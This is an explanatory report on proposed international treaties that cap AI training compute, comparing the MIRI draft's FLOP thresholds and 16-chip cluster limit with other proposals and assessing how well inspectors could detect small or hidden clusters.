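# Treaties that cap large AI training runs and leave small-scale use of open models unverified

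## What these treaties limit and what they leave alone

A training cap is a treaty limit on the total computation that anyone may use to train one AI model. Several proposed international agreements rest on such a cap, including a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit in California. Inspectors would check the large data centres where companies and governments could build the most capable models, but not a student who downloads an existing model and runs it on a rented machine, or a small firm that adapts one to its own paperwork. Drafters leave this small-scale activity alone mainly because inspectors cannot watch every small group of chips, and it is disputed whether doing so is safe.

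### Training, adapting and running a model

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A treaty could limit the training that produces the weights, later changes to them, or the use of the finished model.

Pre-training produces a model's weights. The developer starts with random weights and feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, split into tokens (fragments that average about three quarters of an English word). After each batch, software adjusts all the weights slightly so that the model predicts the next token a little better. Most of a model's general knowledge and ability comes from this stage.

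Post-training is any further training of an already trained model. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse some requests or work through hard problems step by step. Its usual small-scale form is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on a modest set of examples, such as a hospital's discharge letters. The last stage, inference, is running the trained model to get outputs, without changing its weights.

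Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. The difference matters for treaties because a cap in FLOP limits the total number of operations in a run, however long it takes, while a limit in FLOP/s restricts the hardware.

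Two rules of thumb give the rough cost of each stage. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, since working out how to adjust the weights costs roughly twice as much again as the run itself. (Some models use only part of their weights for any one token, and then only that part counts.)

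Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is old by the standards of late 2026, but it is a convenient example because Meta published its parameter and training token counts, which most leading developers keep private. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives a training compute of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table compares that with the compute for a fine-tuning job on 10 million tokens, roughly the text of eighty novels, and for a single long answer.

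| Activity | Approximate FLOP | Time on one H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 15.6 trillion tokens | 4 × 10²⁵ | 3,000 years |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 17 hours |
| One answer of 1,000 tokens | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 2 seconds |

The unit in the last column is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022. At the numerical precision common in training, an H100 can reach about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Real workloads achieve only part of that, and the table's figures are based on 40 per cent. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents, so inspectors can express a mixed collection of hardware as one number.

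Fine-tuning in this example takes about a million times less arithmetic than pre-training, and a single answer takes between 10 billion and 100 billion times less. The times are useful for comparison but don't show what hardware is needed, because memory is a limit before arithmetic is. At two bytes per weight, this model fills 810 gigabytes, about ten times what one H100 holds, so anyone running it needs a server or two unless they compress the weights. Fine-tuning needs even more memory, which people usually reduce by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. Smaller open models run on a single desktop graphics card. Even with these memory needs, adaptation and use take between one chip and a few dozen, while Meta used up to 16,000 for pre-training.

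Post-training and inference can also require a lot of computation, however. Leading developers now put their models through long runs of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This can take nearly as much computation as pre-training. For inference, about 47 billion answers of the length in the table use as many FLOP as the whole pre-training run, and a company with hundreds of millions of users needs very large data centres just to serve them. One person adapting or using a model still needs little computation, and a training cap typically leaves this in its exempt zone, the activity that a treaty permits without monitoring.

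### Why nobody can recall a published model

Many developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and answer customers' requests over the internet. These developers can log requests, refuse some of them, change the model quickly or withdraw it.

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and running the downloaded model requires no further contact with Meta. If the publisher takes down the download page, tightens the licence or releases a safer version, that neither removes nor changes the copies people already have, or any copies made from them. A court could order a holder to delete the file, but only if somebody knew who the holder was. Safety training also offers little protection, because a user who can fine-tune the weights can train much of it away.

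Publishing a model cannot be undone. If a treaty came into force tomorrow, many capable models would already be in circulation, and a cap on new training runs would not affect them.

### Verify the large runs, tolerate the rest

Verification means checking that parties keep to the rules. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines it broadly as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. Verification can expose and deter violations, and let honest parties show that they are honest. The board judges that a developer's own reports to its government are not enough without some outside check.

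Enforcement is the response to a breach, ranging from a formal protest to sanctions or a cut in the supply of chips. Governments may prove a breach and then do nothing, or they may be ready to punish breaches they have no way to detect.

These treaties use the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) as a proxy for what a model can do because negotiators can agree on how to count them. A treaty could in principle limit dangerous capabilities directly, but the techniques for examining a model's inner workings are inadequate for proving anything reliable about them to another party, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Parties can verify the amount of computing power, and how it is divided between training and inference, now or in the near future.

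The board gives further reasons for starting from computing power. Frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, require a great deal of it. The computation used to train them has doubled about every six months for a decade, a roughly million-fold increase. The machines sit in large clusters that are hard to hide. Only a few companies have the resources for frontier development, and a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Computing power also links verification to enforcement, because a supplier can withhold chips but not an algorithm that has already spread.

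Some governments already restrict access to chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The H200 has more memory than the H100 but about the same speed, so it counts as one H100-equivalent if only computing speed is considered. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened access to chips in overseas data centres that rent capacity to Chinese customers. Renting chips abroad is one of the workarounds that the UN board warns about.

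Drawing the line at large runs is appealing because it is hard to cheat with few chips. At the rate in the table, 16,000 H100s complete the Llama run in about ten weeks, while a thousand would need three years and a hundred would need thirty. Anyone who wants to train a frontier model before it becomes outdated therefore needs thousands of chips. At roughly $30,000 each, 16,000 chips cost nearly half a billion dollars, not counting the building or the electricity. Few organisations can do this, whereas millions of people can fine-tune or run a model.

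The UN board describes a reporting scheme that follows the same logic. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that supplies the computing power would confirm the notification before granting access. At first the scheme would cover only large runs, to spare smaller organisations the burden. The board considers it technically feasible but does not address the politics. The scheme is much milder than a training cap, which would also limit the size of runs, but the exemption is the same. It is attractive in both cases because universities, hospitals and small companies can carry on as before, without foreign inspectors asking to see their computers.

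The harm that the exemption allows is much harder to estimate. Even if every party obeys the treaty, some harm could come from models already in circulation, or from adaptations of them that take little compute. If this residual risk is large, the cap adds little safety, however well inspectors enforce it. It is also unclear how long any limit would remain effective, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. A limit that blocks a dangerous model today may let an equally dangerous one through in a few years.

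A government or company that wants to evade the cap has a reason to work below the threshold, for instance by splitting one large project into many small ones or by adapting old models. It can learn from the treaty which activities are not verified. Negotiators could respond with a release ceiling, which would limit how capable or how heavily trained a model may be if its developer publishes the weights. That would slow the growth of what people can do below the threshold. It would also restrict the models available to everyone who relies on open models for ordinary purposes, and how much safety it would add to a cap is debatable.

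### The diplomatic position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no treaty caps AI training. After a September summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue between the two leading AI powers, the US and China, on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", along with a communication channel for incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and China's version of the announcement uses "AI". Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give the other. As of mid-November, public statements had still not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).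 The terms announced by both governments contain no limit on training runs, no inspection of data centres and nothing about open-weight models (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders there that AI's risks needed careful management but that he opposed stringent regulation, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He also told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The most specific result was one Bessent described, as reported by AsiaOne: the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That rule does not limit training.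 The two presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Researchers are preparing for more ambitious agreements. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets out ways to check AI commitments through oversight, technical proofs and computing infrastructure, and cautions that these methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

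## How draft treaties draw the line

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It has fifteen articles, with notes on each. In the draft, superintelligence means an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would stop anyone from building one until researchers know how to do so safely, which may take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and either could veto the decisions of its inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body.

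Scher and colleagues set the draft treaty's limits to prevent superintelligence, so the limits don't rule out a good deal of ordinary misuse. They also worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons and mass surveillance, but they think humanity could probably survive those.

The numbers have stayed the same since November 2025. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the treaty, repeats them, and the conference version that Scher and colleagues published in July 2026 has the same training thresholds.

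### What the draft bans, monitors and leaves alone

Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is 38 times the limit. A run at the limit could train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of such a run at around a million dollars, so the ban also covers runs far below the budgets of the largest companies. Article II presumes that unauthorised training over the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove anyone's intentions.

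A developer needs permission for a training run that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Its government must report the run to the Coalition Technical Body before it starts, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the inspectorate can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

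A parallel draft accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same thresholds as the MIRI draft, but its Article IV lets a run go ahead if the inspectorate neither replies nor asks for more time within 30 days. Under the MIRI draft, a run cannot start if either inspector declines to sign. If relations between the two countries were bad, this rule could effectively ban runs in the monitored band too. The MIRI draft does let the inspectorate make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and some of these could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

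Nobody has to report training runs below 10²² FLOP. That much compute is enough to train a new 7-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion tokens. Scher and colleagues judged that models trained at this scale with 2025 methods had so far appeared innocuous.

The draft treaty limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the full training allowance of 10²⁴ FLOP. It counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, whatever the developer calls it. Otherwise, a company could resume pre-training a powerful old model and use the full allowance.

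Small adaptations fall far below both limits. The fine-tuning job in the earlier table, which trained Llama 3.1 405B on the text of eighty novels, used about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Its owner could use four hundred times as much data, about 4 billion tokens or 33,000 novels, before having to report the run. The ban would begin at ten times the reporting limit. This exemption covers nearly everything that a hospital or a small firm would want to do with an open model, but also much that someone with harmful intentions might want to do.

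The way the treaty counts operations affects all these limits. Chips calculate faster when they use fewer bits per number. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer might argue that an 8-bit operation should count as half a 16-bit one. Article II rules this out by counting either the operations performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.

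### Why models made before the treaty stay in use

Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The weights of many such models would be public by the time a treaty came into force. Scher and colleagues think a treaty could feasibly stop people from making large modifications to those weights, but not from using them, which is the reason for the post-training limit.

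The permission covers closed models as well as open ones. Large data centres could keep answering customers' requests with old models if inspectors can confirm that the chips are not training new ones. A facility would have to shut down if inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing. Small groups of chips could run old models without any checks.

Older arms treaties could be stricter about existing weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed by name the warships each country had to scrap, as a precedent for setting a limit below the current maximum. Their own draft cannot fully follow this precedent because copies of a published model, unlike warships, are not kept in known places. For some time after signing, the most capable AI systems in legal use would probably be ones that the treaty prohibits anyone from training again.

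Scher and colleagues say that governments must sign a treaty before anyone trains a model that could do catastrophic harm simply by being run. Once such a model existed, a treaty would also have to control inference, which would take more invasive measures than their draft contains. In late 2025, MIRI believed that the leading models were not yet dangerous in this sense.

### How sixteen chips relate to the training limits

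A FLOP limit is useful only if inspectors can see the machines that could be used to break it. Article V therefore requires every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Parties would have 120 days to find and list these groups, and to move them where necessary. Owners would keep their chips, and the owner of a small group that had to move could still use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

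Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, work on a task together, or are in servers linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. H100s usually come eight to a server, so a laboratory could keep two servers (16 chips) without telling anyone, but a third in the same building would bring all three under inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are enough to run Llama 3.1 405B. MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

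The number 16 comes from a calculation of how long an undeclared cluster would need to reach each threshold. At 8-bit precision an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half of this, which they call realistic but optimistic. The effective speed of the whole cluster is then:

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

At that speed, reaching 10²² takes about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching the post-training limit takes 73 days, and reaching 10²⁴ takes two years.

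| Size of the run | New model | Model made before the treaty | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight | No oversight | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 to 73 days |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Ban | 73 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | Ban | More than 2 years |

The chip limit protects the main ban fairly well. Few people would commit half a million dollars' worth of hardware to one secret training run for two years, and by the end the model would probably be out of date. MIRI notes that a run that long would be unprecedented and might be detected. The limit does much less for the lower thresholds. Scher and colleagues accept that people could reach the monitored level on undeclared chips. By the same arithmetic, a group with sixteen permitted chips could break the post-training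 ban in under eleven weeks, and inspectors would have no routine access to those chips. For that ban, parties would depend on tip-offs, intelligence work and voluntary compliance.

At 16-bit precision all the times double. Newer chips make little difference, because the allowance is in H100-equivalents.

The level of the cap also determines how small a cluster inspectors have to find. If negotiators raised the ban to 10²⁵ FLOP and still wanted an undeclared cluster to take two years to reach it, they could exempt 160 chips instead of 16. With a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, they could exempt 16,000, as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Scher and colleagues chose a low ban, which makes the inspectors' search difficult. They consider even the 16-chip limit challenging to enforce and say the inspectorate might have to lower it to 8.

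### Where other proposals put their limits

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that only four, including the MIRI draft, give a threshold. The others focus on verification methods.

Two of the four, *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025), combine a ban above a high threshold with a licensing system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button", a set of hardware controls, chip registries and export rules that would make oversized training runs impractical. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a looser arrangement, a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers could train models above a threshold as long as government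 AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, were convinced that the risk was acceptable.

| Proposal | Banned level | Regulated level | Limits on computing speed | Adaptation and existing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring from 10²² | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | Post-training ban above 10²³; existing models stay in use |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example | No separate level | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s), as an example | No FLOP limit on post-training; new models need approval before release |
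| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence from 10²⁵ | Licence from 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s), ban above 10¹⁹ (about 10,000) | Licence for modifications that increase capability |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence from 10²⁵ | Licence from 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s), ban above 10²⁰ (about 100,000) | No FLOP limit on post-training |
| Scholefield and colleagues, conditional treaty | No fixed level; a failed audit pauses development | Audits above a level that safety institutes choose | None specified | Safety institutes decide which computation counts |

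The thresholds for a ban differ by a factor of a thousand. Miotti and Aguirre would set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, which is about 26 times the Llama run and was above the largest training runs known in 2025. Companies could therefore keep building models like that year's leading ones under licence. The MIRI draft would stop that work immediately. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, although Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a ban.

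Proposed thresholds have also changed over time. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on training runs above an agreed threshold, which Scholefield and colleagues report as 10²¹ FLOP. The threshold in *A Narrow Path* is a million times higher. Existing law has used thresholds between these two, but only to trigger extra duties. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

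The speed limits determine how quickly someone could secretly train a model on the largest cluster that needs no licence or inspection. At the full 16-bit speed (half the 8-bit speed in the calculation above), this person would reach the regulated level in a week and the banned level in two years under the MIRI draft. The times are about four months and 32 years under Aguirre's numbers, and about three years and three centuries under Miotti's. Hidden small clusters are therefore a smaller threat to the looser treaties, but those treaties also allow far more powerful models.

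Only the MIRI draft sets a FLOP limit for adapting existing models. The licence in *A Narrow Path* depends on whether a modification makes a model more capable, so it could catch a change that takes little compute but has a large effect, which a FLOP limit would miss. But a regulator would have to learn of the modification and then test the result, and a person working alone on a few chips has little reason to report it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would intervene when a model is released. Under a mechanism they call model locking, chips would encrypt a new model's weights during training, and the model would run outside approved machines only if an oversight body supplied the key. Model locking would not affect weights that are already public, and it requires changes to the chips that Al Ramiah and colleagues expect to take between one and five years.

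### Why drafters count operations when they care about ability

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what trained models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. If a treaty banned a dangerous ability, inspectors could establish a violation only once the dangerous model existed, and by then somebody might have copied it or lost control of it. A developer could also break such a rule by accident.

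A developer can calculate a run's FLOP before training starts, so an inspector has the number when deciding whether to permit the run. Outsiders can later check it against the chips used and the time they took. FLOP also tracks the cost of training. Most importantly, models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, although the relationship is loose.

Tests of finished models are a poor basis for a legal limit. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes in a test's wording can alter the score considerably, and that nobody can list all the ways an AI system might do harm. They quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably no help to someone making a biological weapon, but one that can answer them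 may still be unable to guide a beginner through the laboratory work. A ban based on such a test would therefore cover many harmless models.

Other substitutes also have problems. Counting parameters alone ignores how long a developer trains the model. Data quality matters a great deal but has no standard measure. The campaign group PauseAI added expected capabilities above GPT-4's to its proposed threshold, but conceded that this would be hard to predict and perhaps hard to enforce.

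FLOP is still a crude measure, because two runs of equal size can produce very different models if one developer has better data or methods. For this reason, the MIRI draft also restricts some AI research. Scholefield and colleagues found disagreement over whether the total should include only pre-training or also post-training and inference. The MIRI draft counts every process that changes a model's parameters, so it includes reinforcement learning but not ordinary use.

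Leaving out inference matters more as developers find ways to get better answers by letting a model work longer on each problem. This doesn't change the weights, so no training limit applies. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, this could undermine rules that rely on training compute. The same paper predicts that it will make open-weight models somewhat less important. That is an advantage for a treaty that exempts 16 chips, because if a model needs thousands of chips to run at its best, a person with two servers gets a weaker version of it. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) examined the problem inference scaling poses for MIRI's three thresholds, as part of the institute's fellowship programme.

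### The gamble in choosing a level

The MIRI team says its numbers are guesses. If governments adopted the draft, MIRI writes, they would be "taking a gamble" that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available before the treaty. The unmonitored zone involves a second gamble, that 10²² FLOP would not be enough even if somebody did forbidden research in secret and found a much more efficient way to train.

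Treaty drafters have to guess where to set the compute cap, because no available theory lets them calculate it. Researchers have measured scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting the next token decline as training compute grows. But drafters need to know, for example, when a model could carry out AI research by itself, and nobody has a reliable way to infer that from prediction errors. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, and both have been improving quickly.

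The MIRI team instead relies on experience with existing models. Its ban starts a little below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That model was near the state of the art in August 2025, and the team did not consider it dangerous in the relevant sense. This is reasonable evidence of what 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve in 2025, but weaker evidence of what the same amount would achieve when a treaty takes effect. The team allowed for some improvement by setting the limit below the frontier, and it imagined the treaty entering into force one to two years after publication, of which one year has now passed.

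MIRI defends its caution by comparing the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver ought to brake. The comparison is fair if the danger is real and stopping would do far less harm than the disaster. Someone who thinks that superintelligence is remote, or that developers will learn to control it along the way, has much less reason to accept a ban on million-dollar training runs. The dispute over whether to set the threshold at 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP is therefore largely about how likely disaster is, and measuring FLOP more accurately will not settle it.

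A low limit would deprive people of whatever benefits the forbidden models would have brought. MIRI acknowledges that setting it too low "would leave a huge amount of value on the table". If it were lower still, people doing ordinary computing and hobby projects would start to break the law by accident, which is one reason monitoring begins at 10²². The right level also depends on what the treaty is for. Someone who mainly fears job losses might want a cap so low that no new model ever surpasses the existing ones, since even modest improvements could displace workers. MIRI is mainly concerned about superintelligence, so its limit could in principle allow some progress beyond the present frontier. The team recommends staying below that frontier only because it cannot tell how much progress would be safe.

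A high limit preserves more of those benefits and is easier to enforce. MIRI notes that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips. But it gave this consideration little weight, and admits that inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

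## What inspectors can detect at each scale

Under the MIRI draft, owners must declare every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents. If an owner doesn't declare a group, inspectors' chances of finding it depend mostly on the size of the facility. A site with 100,000 chips shows up clearly in satellite photographs, but a hundred chips are easier to hide because they fit in a shipping container.

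Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared the treaty thresholds, also tried to work out the "enforcement breaking point", the size below which the available inspection methods stop working. They start from the principle that wherever somebody has enough chips to break the agreement, those chips must be under control. This gives inspectors three tasks: watching the chips they know about, following new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They look for a breaking point for each task. Their analysis covers only specialised AI chips and technical feasibility. It leaves out law, commercial objections and how two rival governments would check each other's work.

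### Watching known chips and tracking new ones

Inspectors who know where a facility is can install tamper-proof cameras there, measure the machines' power use and network traffic, and repeat part of a declared computation to check the declared result. If they still have doubts, the operator can switch off the chips in question while inspectors confirm that the chips stay off. As a last resort, the operator shuts down the whole site. Inspectors watch each chip individually, so these methods work in small facilities as well as large ones, although the cost rises with the number of sites.

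Koopmanschap and Barten expect these measures to be sufficient, largely because shutting down a site always works. That is not much comfort to anyone who wants to keep using AI, and the gentler methods are unfinished. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research before anyone could use them. (Scher later became the first author of the MIRI draft.)

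One of the more promising ideas is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast internal connections but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry text answers, which are small, but not the large weight updates that groups must constantly exchange to train a model together. Inspectors could check the connections without reading anyone's code. Groups would have to be smaller under the MIRI draft, because 128 H100s could reach its banned level of training compute on their own in about three months.

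New chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to its final site. A thief is more likely to succeed in diverting a few chips than a few thousand, but there is no particular cluster size at which tracking fails. Nobody can currently build a secret factory for advanced AI chips, and governments could halt production at the few plants that exist.

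If this tracking works, no new chips can disappear, and inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins. As facilities shrink, that search fails before the inspectors' other tasks do.

### How the physical signs fade

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, recognises AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. In August 2026 its public catalogue, *AI Data Centers*, covered 75 large sites in North America, Europe and Asia. One of them, in Omaha, Nebraska, holds about 199,000 H100-equivalents, has 237 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing equipment and cost $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. Those estimates come from satellite images, regulatory filings and data about chips, without an inspection of the building. At Omaha's ratio of power to computing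 capacity, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 120 MW.

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW around the clock and has to remove the same amount of heat, using rows of tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are only economic above 5 to 10 MW. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual.

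At 1,000 H100-equivalents, a facility's cooling equipment no longer looks unusual. The facility can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad, also found at hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices. At 100 H100-equivalents, it needs only ordinary air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | Number of similar sites |
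|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 120 MW | Very large plant, visible in satellite images | Few; Epoch AI's catalogue lists 75 large sites of various sizes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above this power |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus many other buildings |
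| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above this power, plus millions of American businesses |

Koopmanschap and Barten take their counts of data centres from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. The range for 10 MW is probably too low because the estimate omits some company-owned and Chinese facilities.

Electricity records also become less informative at smaller scales. A data centre uses nearly the same power at three in the morning as at noon, unlike most shops and offices. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night, so even a steady 10 MW does not prove that a site contains AI chips. At 1 MW, the site could also be a cold store or a large hospital. Power records are most useful when combined with photographs, because an ordinary-looking building may use more electricity than its appearance suggests.

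The claim that satellites can detect data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single piece of open research. Joshua Clymer wrote software to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this shows detection is possible at 10 MW but does not establish the smallest size anyone could find. Four missed sites are a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than they publish. Scher and colleagues did not run a second test, but their informed judgement is similar. They think finding 100,000 chips is easy, 10,000 is probably fairly easy, 1,000 is unclear, and below 100 it may become quite difficult.

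All these figures also apply only if owners aren't trying to hide their facilities. Concealment can weaken each of the signs, and a government can do more to conceal a facility than a company can, because it controls its airspace and can refuse access to electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

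The scale of computing that satellites can detect will also shift as chips improve, because satellites detect heat and newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will hold 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, which is about 0.44 kW each instead of 1.2. At that ratio, if satellites still miss sites below 10 MW, they will miss facilities holding up to about 23,000 H100-equivalents.

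### Chips without a known owner

Sales records can reveal chips that don't appear in photographs. In the data that Koopmanschap and Barten used, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. It had matched only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total, to particular facilities, though its search for facilities covered only large sites. Ownership is easier to trace because it is concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the computing capacity it tracked at the end of 2025.

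Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, including small known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but the largest could be far smaller, since a million chips could be split into a hundred clusters of 10,000 or a thousand clusters of 1,000. Many of the chips that Epoch AI cannot place may also be in ordinary small data centres rather than hidden ones. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing capacity.

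Governments can go further than outside researchers by requiring owners to report their chips, demanding records from manufacturers and resellers, and interviewing the technicians who build data centres. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful only from 10,000 H100-equivalents upwards and of no use at 100. For groups of 16 to 100 chips, they rely on sales records, whistleblowers and surveillance of the black market, which matters because they estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

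The proposed timetable shows how much harder small clusters are to monitor. Authorities would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those of more than 1,000 by day 10 and those of more than 100 by day 100. Clusters of 16 to 100 chips would take up to two years, although the treaty text gives countries only 120 days to register everything.

The draft treaty lets foreign inspectors demand entry to suspicious sites at most 20 times a year in any one country, and only if the Executive Council, which the United States and China lead, agrees by consensus. Twenty visits may be enough to check a short list of suspicious 10 MW sites, but not to search thousands of ordinary-looking buildings without a tip.

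### Why use is harder to verify than training

Inspectors only have to count operations to enforce a training cap. To enforce a rule about use, they would need to know what people asked a model and what it answered, because a request for help with a vaccine may take as many operations as a request for help with a weapon.

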